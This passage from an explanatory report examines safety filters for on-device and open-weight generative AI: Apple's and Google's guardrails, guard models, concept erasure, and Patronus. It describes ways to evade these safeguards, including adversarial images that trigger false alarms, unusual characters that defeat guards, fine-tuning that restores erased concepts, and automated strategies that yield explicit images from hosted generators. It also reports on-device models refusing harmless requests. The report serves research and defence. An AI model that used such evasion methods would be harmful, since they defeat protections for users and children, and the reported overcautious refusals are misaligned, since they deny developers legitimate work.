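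All of these experiments measure what a skilled person can do, and most offenders may behave very differently. In 2020 the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation received more than 21 million reports, the great majority from Facebook. Technology companies were already scanning their servers for known images, so many people were evidently sharing such material without disguising it well enough to avoid detection. Some of them would probably have been just as careless with a scanner on their phones. The offenders described earlier, who avoid cloud services because companies keep records, would probably have turned off iCloud Photos, which was enough to avoid Apple's check.

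Apple delayed the launch after researchers published their attacks, then abandoned the plan in December 2022, according to *apple expanding communication safety* (2023). Apple kept Communication Safety, which was a separate feature.

### Known pictures and new ones

NeuralHash would have done little about generative models even if nobody could have evaded it. A perceptual hash can show only that a picture is nearly identical to one on a list, and a newly generated picture isn't on any list. The system can catch copies of that picture once an investigator has found it and added its hash, but by then someone with a generator on their own computer could have made many new pictures.

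A classifier learns during training what pictures of a certain kind have in common, so it can score a picture nobody has seen before without needing a list of known images. This lets SafetyCore and Communication Safety blur a nude image made a minute ago by a camera or a model.

Classifier scores are less reliable evidence than hash matches. When a hash matches, a person has usually examined the original picture, so the main uncertainty is whether the match is accidental. A high nudity score means only that the picture resembles the nude pictures in the training data, and most nude pictures are legal. A mistake matters much more if it leads to a police report than if it triggers a warning the user can dismiss. Abelson and colleagues point out that people send billions of messages a day, so an error rate of one in a thousand would leave millions for staff to review.

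A classifier trained specifically on abuse images might also leak them, since researchers have extracted training data from other models. Abelson and colleagues argue that large parts of such a classifier would have to stay on a server, where the operator can watch for suspicious queries. A general nudity detector can learn from legal pictures of adults, so it is much easier to put on a phone.

### The argument in *Bugs in our Pockets*

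Abelson and colleagues would object to client-side scanning even if it were accurate. A scanner that reports to the authorities works against the device's owner, unlike antivirus software, which also examines everything on a device but does so for the owner's benefit. Client-side scanning could also examine files that the owner never meant to share, while scanning on a server covers only what people upload.

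Abelson and colleagues worry mainly that the scanner's purpose would expand. The same software could detect political images as easily as abuse images, and only a policy decision would prevent it. Owners could not check which images their phones were scanning for, because the organisations that keep the list of abuse images can't publish illegal pictures. Abelson and colleagues praise Apple for publishing its design, which would have scanned only pictures bound for iCloud. But Apple could have removed that limit with a software update, and a government could have ordered it to do so.

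In 2009, China required a program called Green Dam on all new personal computers. It was advertised as a pornography filter, but it also looked for political and religious terms, such as the name of the banned movement Falun Gong, and reported them to the authorities. It was so badly written that any website a user visited could take control of the computer. Green Dam shows that a government can use a pornography filter for political surveillance, although it is weaker evidence about countries where courts and newspapers can challenge the government.

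Abelson and colleagues include systems that only warn the user in their definition of client-side scanning, and state that their analysis holds regardless of who gets the alert. That seems too strong for a warning that an adult has chosen to turn on, because nobody else learns about the picture and the user can ignore a false alarm or turn the feature off. The concern that scanning will expand still applies. Communication Safety began by detecting nudity in one app, and Apple has since extended it to other apps and to gore and violence. Few people will object to those additions, but Apple made them by updating software that was already on people's phones. The next changes may not be voluntary, since the British government plans to make Apple and Google block nude images on children's phones, as Stanciuc reported in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (2026).

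### How accurate today's detectors are

Apple's and Google's help pages give no error rates for their nudity detectors, and nobody seems to have published an independent test of the 2026 versions. An accuracy test would require only a phone and a few thousand legal pictures, not the model's weights. Nobody seems to have published an attack on Apple's current detector like the one on SafetyCore either.

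Studies of public detectors suggest what such a test might find. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested a detector of exposed body parts on pictures chosen for their obvious nudity. The detector missed 21% and 25% of the body parts in two collections of existing images and 12% in a collection of generated ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, roughly the Stable Diffusion checker's best result on ordinary photographs, a child who received 20 harmless pictures a day would see one wrongly blurred about every five days.

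Apple's and Google's detectors may be much better or worse than this. Even a single model's scores can vary widely between tests. *KidsNanny* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.77 on 1,054 images for ShieldGemma 2, a public image classifier from Google. The model's developers had reported 0.64 for sexual images from UnsafeBench. Different thresholds, instructions or test images could explain the gap.

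SafeToNet, which makes a nudity blocker for children's phones, acknowledges that its product misses some harmful pictures and blocks some safe ones. It mentions blurred, cropped and badly lit images among the difficult cases. People take many such pictures with their phones, so a detector may perform worse in daily use than on a clean research dataset.

How disruptive a false alarm is depends on what the phone does next. An adult can reveal a wrongly blurred photo with a tap, while a child under 13 may have to find a parent. PetaPixel's *iOS 26 Can Freeze FaceTime Video if Nudity is Detected* (2025) reports that a test version of iOS 26 paused both sound and picture during FaceTime calls when it detected nudity. The caller could resume, but a false alarm would still interrupt the conversation.

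Some pictures never reach the detector. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (October 2026) reported that test accounts for a 13-year-old could get 135 apps that could undress people in photos or put them into explicit videos. Parental controls did not affect whether the accounts could download them. The investigation tested the app stores rather than the nudity detectors. Communication Safety checks pictures that a child receives or shares in the apps it covers, so a child could make a fake nude of a classmate in one of these apps and look at it there without the phone checking it.

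## Experiments on guard models for local language models

Language models that run on a phone or laptop need a filter that can judge text, and developers often use a guard model for this. An attacker may want to get harmful text past the guard or make it block harmless text.

### What a guard reads and returns

A program with a guard model usually calls the guard twice. It first sends the guard the user's prompt, and passes the prompt to the language model only if the guard labels it safe. It then sends the guard the prompt together with the language model's reply, because a reply such as "about two hours" could be harmless or dangerous depending on the question.

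Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* documents Llama Guard, a family of downloadable language models that act as guards. Each request contains a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess only the last message. The model outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. The default list has 14 categories, including violent crimes and election falsehoods, and developers can rewrite it, so two apps with the same guard may block different things. *Qwen3Guard*, another downloadable guard, has a third label, "controversial", for borderline text.

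Chat programs often display a reply while the model is still writing it, so text can appear before a check rejects it. Image checkers don't have this problem. Google's *GenAiException.ErrorCode* lists the errors that an Android app can receive from Google's on-device model. If a reply fails the policy check, the error may arrive partway through, and Google suggests removing the text already on the screen, which the user may have read by then.

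The argument from control applies here too, because the operator (whoever assembles the program) adds the calls to the guard and can leave them out. A guard also takes up memory and slows every reply, so even operators with no interest in harmful text have a reason to omit it.

### Refusals that remain without the guard

Developers also train language models to refuse some requests. These refusals come from the model's own weights, so they remain when the operator removes the guard.

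A news app developer relaxed Apple's filters and reported the results in *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, a thread on Apple's developer forum. The safety errors stopped, but the model itself often declined to summarise articles. The developer found this worse in one respect, because an app can detect a filter's block as an error, whereas a refusal arrives as ordinary text. An Apple engineer confirmed that software can't always tell a refusal from an answer, and warned that the model's stated reasons for refusing were unreliable.

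Trained-in safeguards can also fail. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used well-known methods to raise attack success rates against specially protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

### Guards small enough for a phone

Llama Guard 4, the latest version, has 12 billion parameters (weights) and runs on a single graphics card. It can assess a picture together with a prompt, but Meta doesn't support its use on AI-generated pictures, so it can't simply replace an image generator's output checker. For phones and similar devices, Meta still directs developers to the older Llama Guard 3 1B, which has about a billion parameters.

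*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Delpierre Coudert and colleagues, 2024) describes a quantized version for phones. On an ordinary Android phone's processor, the model began its answer within 2.5 seconds. Since the answer may be only the word "safe", most of the wait comes before that first word, and an app that checks both prompt and reply makes the user wait twice. The file is 440 MB, about a seventh the size of the original, and Fedorov and colleagues report that the model classifies text about as well as the original or better.

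Google's guard models are called ShieldGemma. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* lists text versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and an image version with 4 billion, and Google's *ShieldGemma* documentation still presented these as the current versions in January 2026. Even the smallest is large for a phone. Apple's entire on-device language model has about 3 billion parameters, so adding a guard with 2 billion would increase the total by about two-thirds.

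Researchers have tried to reduce the delay that guard models add. *LiteLMGuard* (2025) describes a guard that worked with seven small on-device language models and added about 135 milliseconds. It filtered prompts with 94% accuracy, a measure that counts both missed harmful prompts and false alarms as errors. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) notes that current guards generally take seconds on an ordinary processor, and that their scores can't be compared directly because their makers define harm differently.

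*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested several guards as shipped, including Llama Guard 3 1B and the smallest ShieldGemma, on three collections that included jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its rules), and judged them unreliable across tasks. This is a reason to test a guard before installing it, but a guard that looks for harmful subjects may still detect those well even if it is poor at detecting jailbreaks.

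A newer type of guard checks actions instead of text. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) describes one for agents, which are programs that operate a phone's apps for the owner. It assesses each proposed action, such as a payment, before the agent carries it out. With the guard, fully successful attacks on a benchmark of 110 tasks fell from 13 to 3, and completed tasks rose from 48 to 58. The protected agent ran on a model with 27 billion parameters, nine times as many as Apple's on-device model, so the result doesn't show how a complete system would perform on a phone.

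### What Apple and Google let developers switch off

Apple's Foundation Models framework lets apps use the language model built into the company's operating systems. In the developer talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), Apple explains that filters it calls guardrails check the model's input and output. The input includes the developer's instructions, the user's prompt and any calls to outside tools.

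According to Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* documentation, an app's developer chooses the guardrails when setting up the model, and one option is a permissive setting for tasks such as summarising. In the forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a member of Apple's team recommended it "to turn the guardrails off", while warning that it wasn't always appropriate. The setting applies only to plain text, so the default guardrails stay on when an app asks the model to fill in fixed fields, such as a player's name and date of birth.

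Google's on-device model, Gemini Nano, runs inside an Android system service called AICore. *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) describes three layers of protection: safety training in the model, more safety data when Google fine-tunes it for a particular kind of app, and filters on the prompt and the result. According to Google's *Gemini Nano* page, the filters are inside AICore, so the app receives only results that have passed them.

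The options in Google's *Get started with Prompt API* control things like the randomness and length of a reply. None of them affects safety, although Google doesn't say the filters can't be disabled. The service also doesn't support phones with an unlocked bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. Owners unlock it to install a modified version of Android, which could contain an altered AICore.

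| Safeguard | Can the app's developer switch it off? | Can the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable guard, such as Llama Guard 3 1B | Yes, by not calling it | Yes, if they can change the program |
| Apple's on-device guardrails | Yes, for plain text | Only through an app that relaxes them |
| Gemini Nano's filters | Google documents no way to | Google documents no way to |
| Refusals trained into a model | No, short of altering or evading the model | No, short of altering or evading the model |

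A Mac owner who can write a short program can choose Apple's permissive guardrail setting. The model on Apple's servers is stricter. In autumn 2026, developers complained in Apple's *Foundation Models* forum that the server model has no setting for adjusting its guardrails.

AICore limits how many requests each app can make, which slows an attacker who works by trial and error. But it keeps no record of prompts or results in order to protect privacy, so nobody can check a user's past requests for signs of an attack.

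These filters cover only the built-in models. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, one developer saw Apple's model reject a journal entry about a violent crime against a friend, and considered switching to a downloaded model whenever that happened. Google makes developers "solely responsible" for the safety of their apps, according to its *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*.

### False alarms without an attacker

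Apple's forum contains many complaints about harmless text being blocked. The maker of a camping app reported errors on more than half of all prompts, including questions about purifying water. In a 2025 test version, the model wouldn't name the capital of France but answered the same question about the fictional Gondor and Westeros. The next test version fixed this.

A developer reported in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* that the guardrails in a test version of iOS 27 blocked questions about the snooker player Judd Trump. His surname probably triggered the block, although the developer didn't report trying other players. The permissive setting solved the problem for plain text, but not for the structured replies the app needed.

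An app can also stop working even if its developer changes nothing. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer reported that requests which used to work began to fail around the release of iOS 26.5.

Apple's cloud model refused to explain a song by the Moody Blues, then accepted the same request 52 seconds later. A model can word its reply differently each time, so the output filter may have checked different text. An attacker can exploit this variation by repeating a request, as with image generators.

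These complaints, like the forum threads about the Stable Diffusion checker, show what kinds of errors occur but not how often. Apple's staff acknowledged the false alarms and asked for examples.

### False alarms on purpose

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, altered harmless pictures so that a guard would block them. Their imagined attacker posts the pictures online and waits for other people to download them and submit them to an app. The attacker has the guard's weights but doesn't know what users will type, so the picture has to cause a false alarm with almost any prompt. One test prompt was a request to repaint a teal van bright red.

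An earlier method, MLLM-Refusal, adjusts a picture until the guard answers "unsafe" to a set of sample prompts. This works very well on those prompts and less well on new ones. Shi and colleagues added a second aim. They ran a varied collection of genuinely unsafe pictures through the guard's image encoder and moved the harmless picture's embedding towards theirs. In simplified form, the attack looks for a small change δ to picture I that reduces

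loss = −log P(unsafe | I + δ, T) + λ × D(I + δ)

Here T is a sample prompt, and P is the probability that the guard answers "unsafe". D is smaller when the altered picture's embedding is closer to those of the unsafe pictures, and λ sets how much that closeness counts. The attack succeeded 38% of the time with one unsafe picture as the guide and 85% of the time with 100, presumably because the calculation then relied on what the pictures had in common.

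The researchers tested four open-weight guards on everyday photographs from two research collections, sampling 100 from each. These are the success rates for one collection, with the larger of two permitted changes:

| Guard | MLLM-Refusal, new prompts | New attack, sample prompts | New attack, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 68.7% | 98.9% | 82.8% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 62.3% | 98.2% | 79.2% |
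| Qwen-Guard | 64.8% | 97.1% | 85.9% |
| ShieldVLM | 62.3% | 95.3% | 75.6% |

The new attack succeeded with new prompts 70.4% to 85.9% of the time across both collections and both sizes of change. The 84% in the paper's abstract comes from one combination. The experiments used so few photographs that differences of a few percentage points between guards mean little.

The guards flagged almost nothing before any alteration. The researchers had already discarded photographs that Llama Guard flagged and replaced prompts that set off an alarm, so this result doesn't measure the guards' normal false alarm rate.

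Attackers could also aim for a particular category of harm. Llama Guard labelled harmless pictures as violent crime in 80.6% of attempts aimed at that label, and as sex-related crime in 79.8% of attempts aimed at that one. Compressing the pictures, as many websites do, reduced the general attack's success rate on Llama Guard from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing them reduced it to 61.4%. Shi and colleagues describe the changes to the pictures as imperceptible and support this with samples and an automatic measure of visual difference, but they did not ask viewers whether they noticed the changes.

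### What an attacker gains from a false alarm

The direct effect is denial of service. A competitor could use such pictures to make an image-editing site reject its own customers, and a site that penalises repeated violations might suspend them too. Someone running a guard at home faces no such penalty but can turn the guard off, after which it catches nothing.

Shi and colleagues mention this risk but did not test whether people would react that way. The evidence comes from accidental false alarms. People disabled the Stable Diffusion checker because it blocked harmless pictures, and Apple's staff recommended relaxing the guardrails for the same reason. Instead of evading a guard, an attacker could therefore trigger many false alarms so that the user disables it. Letting users dismiss a single warning would make them less tempted to disable the guard, but they could also dismiss correct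 warnings.

### Altering text

A picture is easier to alter than a sentence because each pixel can be made very slightly brighter or darker, while words have no intermediate values. A white-box attacker can calculate how to change a word's embedding to lower a guard's score, but the resulting embedding may not match any actual word.

The attacker therefore has to search among real words or fragments. If a guard recognises 50,000 fragments, a prompt of ten fragments has about 500,000 possible single replacements and more than 100 billion pairs of replacements. The weights help narrow the search, but the reworded prompt must also keep its original meaning for the language model.

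An attacker running a model at home can use prompts that look as odd as they like, because nobody else will read them. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) tested systems that detect jailbreaks and hidden instructions, and found that unusual characters alone defeated some of them almost completely, with little effort. It also tested alterations that were hard for people to notice, which exploited gaps in the detectors' training.

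### From a public guard to a hosted one

A website that runs a downloaded guard model is exposed in the same way as one that runs the Stable Diffusion checker, because an attacker can prepare an input on an identical copy. The input may still fail if the site changes it before the guard checks it, for example by compressing a picture.

When Shi and colleagues tried pictures prepared for one guard on the other three, the success rate was only between 0.7% and 3.7%. They attribute the low rate to the guards' different image encoders. This helps their imagined attacker, a company that could disrupt a competitor's service without affecting its own.

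Attacks on text may carry over better from one model to another. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on language models, notes that attackers who use surrogate models need fewer attempts on the target. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* found that using public models made attacks more effective against Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, the only hosted detector it tested.

Guards may share weaknesses because their makers reuse each other's work. For example, *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* trains small guards to imitate Llama Guard 3 and uses training examples from the makers of another guard, WildGuard. The small guards could inherit Llama Guard 3's mistakes, although this would need testing.

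### Evidence from real devices

Very little of this evidence comes from guards in everyday use. Fedorov and colleagues measured speed on a phone, and *LiteLMGuard* reports tests on several devices, but these tests don't show how the guards perform over months of use by ordinary people. Shi and colleagues attacked downloadable guards rather than any company's finished app. The only guard whose size they give has 11 billion parameters, far more than a guard meant for phones.

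Apple's talk and Google's developer pages explain where the companies' filters operate but not how often they make mistakes. The other evidence is mainly developers' complaints, which concern only harmless text that a guard blocked, because developers get an error message when that happens but not when the guard lets harmful text through.

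## Experiments on building safety into the model or keeping the check elsewhere

A user can delete a separate filter and still have a working generator. Developers and researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the generator so that it no longer makes unwanted pictures, or by running the check somewhere the user can't alter it.

### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to change a generator is to leave unwanted pictures out of its training data. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, using a nudity classifier from LAION to decide which images to drop.

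Stability AI removed pornography from the training data but kept pictures of children. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, gave child protection as the reason, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote. Image models can combine things they have learned separately, such as an astronaut and a horse. A model that has learned from both pictures of children and adult pornography might combine those too, even if it was never trained on abuse imagery.

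Many users were angry. Creative Bloq quoted one who wrote that the filter reacted to "every other classical painting", and another who thought the choice belonged to the end user. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Part of the anger was instead about the new version no longer imitating named artists on request. Fortune (2022) reported that this happened because Stability AI had replaced OpenAI's text encoder with one from LAION, which responded differently to artists' names, and not because it had removed the artists' work.

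The complaint about overblocking had some basis. Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made it harder to get good pictures of people. The company released version 2.1 within weeks, after further training on less strictly filtered data. Leu and colleagues later audited the LAION detector and found that it wrongly flagged photographs of women far more often than those of men. If Stability AI used that detector, the first filter probably removed many more photographs of women than of men.

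A mistake in filtering the training data affects everyone who downloads the model, and no setting can reverse it, whereas a mistake by an output checker loses a single picture for one user.

Li and colleagues compared version 2.1 with version 1.4, which had no such filtering. They used the 931 sex-related prompts in I2P, a collection that *Safe Latent Diffusion* drew from real users' prompts. They tried each prompt five times, and four people judged the pictures. Version 1.4 produced at least one unsafe picture for 40% of the prompts, and version 2.1 did so for 32%. The drop was larger for prompts from two automated attacks, from 47% to 15% for SneakyPrompt and from 85% to 21% for MMA-Diffusion. But those attacks use a text encoder to choose their wording, so version 2.1's new encoder probably accounts for some of the improvement.

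Mostaque's other option was to remove images of children from the training data. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach, first comparing more than 20 ways of detecting children in captioned images. The best method found 94% of the images with children in one collection, but also flagged 35% of those without. In a training set of billions of images, the 6% it missed would amount to millions of pictures.

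The researchers then trained small models of the Stable Diffusion 1 type from scratch, with and without the filter. They could not lawfully test for abuse imagery, so they chose a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses. If a single picture succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With hand-written prompts, the two filtered models needed 12 and 9 attempts to reach a 95% chance of producing the combination, which implies success rates of roughly 23% and 30% per picture. The filter therefore made the combination less likely but far from impossible. After a short round of fine-tuning, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones. Fine-tuning could also restore the concept to a model that had never seen it. Creţu and colleagues conclude that this kind of filtering gives limited protection to models that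 stay on a server and none to models people can download. Filtering also made the models worse at harmless subjects such as playgrounds.

The exact numbers don't carry over to the content the filter is meant to prevent, because that content may be easier or harder for a model to produce than a child wearing glasses. The fine-tuning result probably still applies, because it doesn't depend on how many pictures the filter missed. Mostaque made the same point in 2022, when he told critics they could fine-tune explicit content back in.

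Newer developers still filter their training data. Black Forest Labs (2026) removes several categories of nude and pornographic material, along with known abuse images, before training its FLUX models. Its reason, similar to Mostaque's, is that a model might combine lawful features into an unlawful picture. The company joined the Internet Watch Foundation, which gave it access to the foundation's detection tools (IWF, 2025). It also fine-tunes its models for safety after the main training. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) describes the filtering only in general terms, as covering "harmful and illegal content". Such filtering is useful because it makes accidental or casual requests less likely to succeed, but Creţu and colleagues' results give no reason to expect it to stop someone willing to fine-tune the model.

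### Erasing a concept after training

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so many researchers edit the finished model instead. ESD, an early method from Gandikota and colleagues, fine-tunes the model to respond to a word such as "nudity" as if the prompt were blank. Methods like this often fail to remove the concept completely.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *OPSD-Erase*. A generator makes a picture in dozens of steps, each starting from the unfinished picture left by the last. Some older methods train the edited model on unfinished pictures from the original model, and others do not train on the steps at all. But the edited model's own steps produce different unfinished pictures, and these methods have not trained it to handle those safely.

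OPSD-Erase trains the model on the unfinished pictures it actually reaches. During training, the edited model generates a picture from an unsafe prompt. At each step, a frozen copy of the original model receives the same unfinished picture with a safe version of the prompt, and its next step becomes the target. If μ(x, c) is the next unfinished picture that a model makes from x under prompt c, the training reduces

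loss = Σ ½ ‖μ_edited(xⱼ, unsafe prompt) − μ_original(xⱼ, safe prompt)‖²

where the xⱼ are the unfinished pictures from the edited model's own run. Harmless prompts are mixed into the training, with both models receiving the same prompt, so that the edited model continues to handle ordinary requests as before.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on Z-Image, a newer open model. Besides I2P, they used four collections of prompts from automated attacks. The table gives the share of pictures in which NudeNet, the detector of exposed body parts, detected nudity.

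| Prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | After erasure | Z-Image | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 34.7% | 0.5% | 10.6% | 1.1% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 79.0% | 0.6% | 42.3% | 0% |
| P4D | 83.4% | 2.0% | 46.4% | 0% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 59.5% | 0% | 41.8% | 1.3% |
| UnlearnDiff | 57.8% | 0% | 17.6% | 2.8% |

By most measures, the edited models still made ordinary pictures about as well as before. An edit can also lower the unsafe rate by ruining the model. When the researchers used a version of ESD to try to erase a wider range of content from Z-Image, only 1.3% of the pictures were unsafe, but the model's score on a test of following prompts fell from 61 to 14. With OPSD-Erase, 4.1% were unsafe and the score was 55.

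These reductions are large, but several recent methods achieve nearly the same. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, TRCE had already cut the I2P figure to 1.3%, and two other methods did slightly better than OPSD-Erase on the MMA-Diffusion prompts. Results for older methods vary widely between papers. Zheng and colleagues report that ESD left 31% of I2P pictures unsafe, while Li and colleagues found unsafe pictures for only 9% of prompts, even though each prompt had five chances to produce one. The two teams measured success differently and may also have used different versions of ESD.

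NudeNet may also have missed some failures. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) compared it with human judges on pictures from four hosted image generators, and NudeNet detected only 5% to 24% of the explicit ones. Those pictures had already got past other filters, so they were probably harder to recognise than the average nude from Stable Diffusion. Still, incomplete erasure might produce pictures that are only partly explicit, and NudeNet could miss those too.

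The attack prompts came from ready-made collections, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an attacker searched for prompts that worked on the edited model. OPSD-Erase is meant for cases where people switch off filters, not where they change the model's weights. The researchers assume that the attacker won't fine-tune the model because they accept that retraining could bring the concept back.

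### Patronus: a filter inside the decoder

Li and colleagues designed Patronus to resist fine-tuning as well. It builds the output check into the decoder, which produces the final full-size picture, so a user who deletes the decoder gets no picture.

The first stage teaches the decoder to refuse. The researchers took ordinary and pornographic images, compressed them with the matching encoder, and trained the decoder to restore the ordinary ones but return a blank for the others. Leaving out some weighting factors, the training reduces

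loss = ‖D(E(x)) − x‖² + ‖V(D(E(u))) − V(0)‖²

Here x is an ordinary image, u an unsafe one, E the encoder, D the decoder and 0 a blank image. V is a separate network that summarises what a picture looks like. Comparing summaries is less strict than forcing every pixel to zero and does less damage to the decoder's normal work.

Compressed photographs differ slightly from the compressed pictures that a diffusion model generates. The researchers therefore captioned their images with another AI model, used the captions as prompts, and trained the decoder on the results too. The decoder then works as a filter, but a little fine-tuning could undo the filtering.

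The second stage prepares the decoder for that attack by simulating it about 1,500 times. In each round, the program makes a temporary copy of the decoder and fine-tunes it on unsafe images, as an attacker would. It then measures how far the copy's output is from a blank and adjusts the real decoder to reduce that distance. If θ₀ stands for the real decoder's weights and θ₁ for the copy's weights after the simulated attack, the update is

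θ₀ ← θ₀ − η × (gradient of the loss at θ₁)

where η sets the size of the change. The aim is to find weights from which fine-tuning makes little progress. The simulated attacks use different training settings so that the decoder doesn't learn to resist just one. The researchers gave the denoising network similar treatment, and kept training both parts on harmless images.

The table gives attack success rates without fine-tuning. SafeGen is another erasure method. As before, a prompt succeeded if people judged at least one of its five pictures unsafe.

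| Prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ESD | SafeGen | Patronus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 40% | 9% | 40% | 3% |
| SneakyPrompt | 47% | 5% | 16% | 3% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 85% | 28% | 10% | 1% |

Patronus interfered with only about 1% of harmless prompts, but a user who asks for a picture of dolphins and gets a blank image can't fix the problem by turning off the checker.

The gap between Patronus and older methods was much wider after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues measured how closely the pictures matched unsafe prompts, using CLIP similarity multiplied by 100. A black image scores about 16. ESD reached 32.5 after one step of fine-tuning and SafeGen reached 34.2 within ten, while Patronus stayed at around 17.5. In a longer test, Patronus resisted attackers with fewer than 2,000 images and 500 steps, but beyond that it began to produce occasional unsafe pictures. Li and colleagues describe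 this as ten times the data and 25 times the computation needed to defeat the older methods.

A twenty-five-fold increase still leaves an attacker with little work. At the speed of Creţu and colleagues' fine-tuning runs on a model of the same design, 500 steps would take less than two minutes. Some steps are more demanding than others, and an attacker would need more than 500 to get reliable results, but the work still seems closer to an evening's than a month's. Collecting a few thousand images may be harder for some people.

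An attacker might also replace the protected decoder with the original, which anyone can download. The paper's adaptive attack experiments cover part of this. In one, the researchers combined the original decoder with the protected denoising network and fine-tuned the network. In another, they combined the original denoising network with the protected decoder and fine-tuned the decoder. They report that the remaining protected part still prevented unsafe pictures in both cases.

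They did not test replacing both the decoder and the denoising network with the originals, which would restore Stable Diffusion 1.4. Patronus can't protect a model that is already public. It could help a developer who applied it before the first release, never published an unprotected version of either part, and didn't reuse a decoder from an earlier model.

Even the tests with one part replaced are inconclusive. They rely largely on training error, which the researchers expect to stay high if the attack is failing. For the decoder, the most successful attack brought the error down to 0.019, compared with about 0.003 for the original, but it was still falling at step 50, the last one reported. For the denoising network, two of the five training algorithms brought the error close to the original's.

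The main experiments tested sexual content on a single model from 2022, and a smaller test used pictures of weapons. Patronus is good evidence that developers can make fine-tuning harder than ESD or SafeGen did. So far, only its designers have tested attacks against it.

### Moving the check out of the user's reach

Instead of changing the model, a developer could let the user's computer generate pictures and have a server check them. The program would send each finished picture to the server and show it only after the server approved it. This costs the developer much less than generating the pictures on its own machines.

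By itself, though, this arrangement is no harder to remove than a local checker. The complete picture is already on the user's computer, so a user who can edit the program can delete the request to the server and display the picture anyway.

The server therefore has to hold something the generator needs. It could keep the decoder, so that the user's computer produces only compressed pictures, or supply a key to decrypt the model's weights. A key alone isn't enough, because a person who controls the computer can copy the decrypted weights from memory. Keeping the decoder on the server works only if the user can't get a compatible one elsewhere.

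Protected hardware is meant to prevent the copying. Some processors have an isolated area whose memory the rest of the computer can't read, and the model could be decrypted and run there. With integrity checks, a chip in the device signs a statement of which software has started, and the server rejects any device whose software has changed. Google applies a simple restriction of this kind by not supporting Gemini Nano on phones with an unlocked bootloader.

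Such measures would stop most people, but an image model takes up several gigabytes and needs a fast graphics processor, so it may not run in the isolated area of an ordinary laptop. The protection also has to hold on every device, because if one skilled person extracts the weights and posts them online, anyone can run the model without the check.

The costs fall mainly on people who have done nothing wrong:

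- **Privacy.** The server sees the pictures, including lawful ones that the user wanted to keep private. Sending only an embedding would reveal less, but an embedding still represents what is in the picture. A company could promise to keep no records, but then it couldn't notice an account that was repeatedly testing the filter.
- **Offline use.** Without a connection, the program must either refuse to show the picture or show it unchecked. Many people run a model at home so that they don't depend on a company's server.
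- **Openness.** The developer can't publish the weights in a usable form, because people would run them without the protected program. Outside researchers then lose the ability to examine the model and its filter, and users can't correct a filter that blocks too much.

A company that already sells a closed app may accept these drawbacks, but they are much harder to reconcile with an open-weight model, which people choose because they can inspect it, alter it and run it without permission.

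### Hosted filters can still be evaded

A company that keeps both the generator and the filter on its own servers prevents users from deleting the filter. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested how well such systems resist evasion. They used a language model whose refusals had been removed to write general strategies for wording a request, turn the strategies into prompts, and revise them according to how well the resulting pictures scored. Earlier programs usually edited one prompt at a time.

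For each service, the program made 2,500 requests to develop its strategies, then another 1,500 using the best five. It submitted every prompt three times, and one explicit picture was enough to count as a success. The table gives the second-stage results for nudity, first as scored by an AI judge and then counting only pictures that people confirmed as explicit.

| Service | AI judge | Confirmed by people |
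|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 5.1% | 3.3% |

The 3.3% rate for GPT-Image-2 still means about 16 successful prompts out of roughly 500. Some other kinds of content, such as graphic violence, were easier to obtain. The estimated success rate for graphic violence was 19% on GPT-Image-2 and 21% on Nano Banana 2, although the judges agreed less often about which of those pictures broke the rules. The judges belonged to the research team, so an independent panel might have judged some pictures differently.

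Hosting still made a big difference. SneakyPrompt, which succeeded 57% of the time against DALL·E 2 in 2023, had no confirmed successes against DALL·E 3. Part of the change comes from stricter scoring. One older attack's success rate was 100% when measured with its own detector and 0% with the new judge. But hosts can also improve their filters for every user at once. Kharlapenko and colleagues simulated this using a FLUX.2 model and OpenAI's moderation service. An attack program trained against a lenient threshold succeeded with 13% of its pictures, but with none when the researchers made the threshold much stricter. Such a strict threshold would presumably block many harmless pictures too.

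A developer can't impose a new threshold on a copy of a model that someone has already downloaded. Hosts can, but they don't always choose the strictest setting. OpenAI, for example, lets developers select much more permissive moderation for its GPT-Image models. The table gives results for the stricter default.

### Testing for illegal capabilities without generating anything

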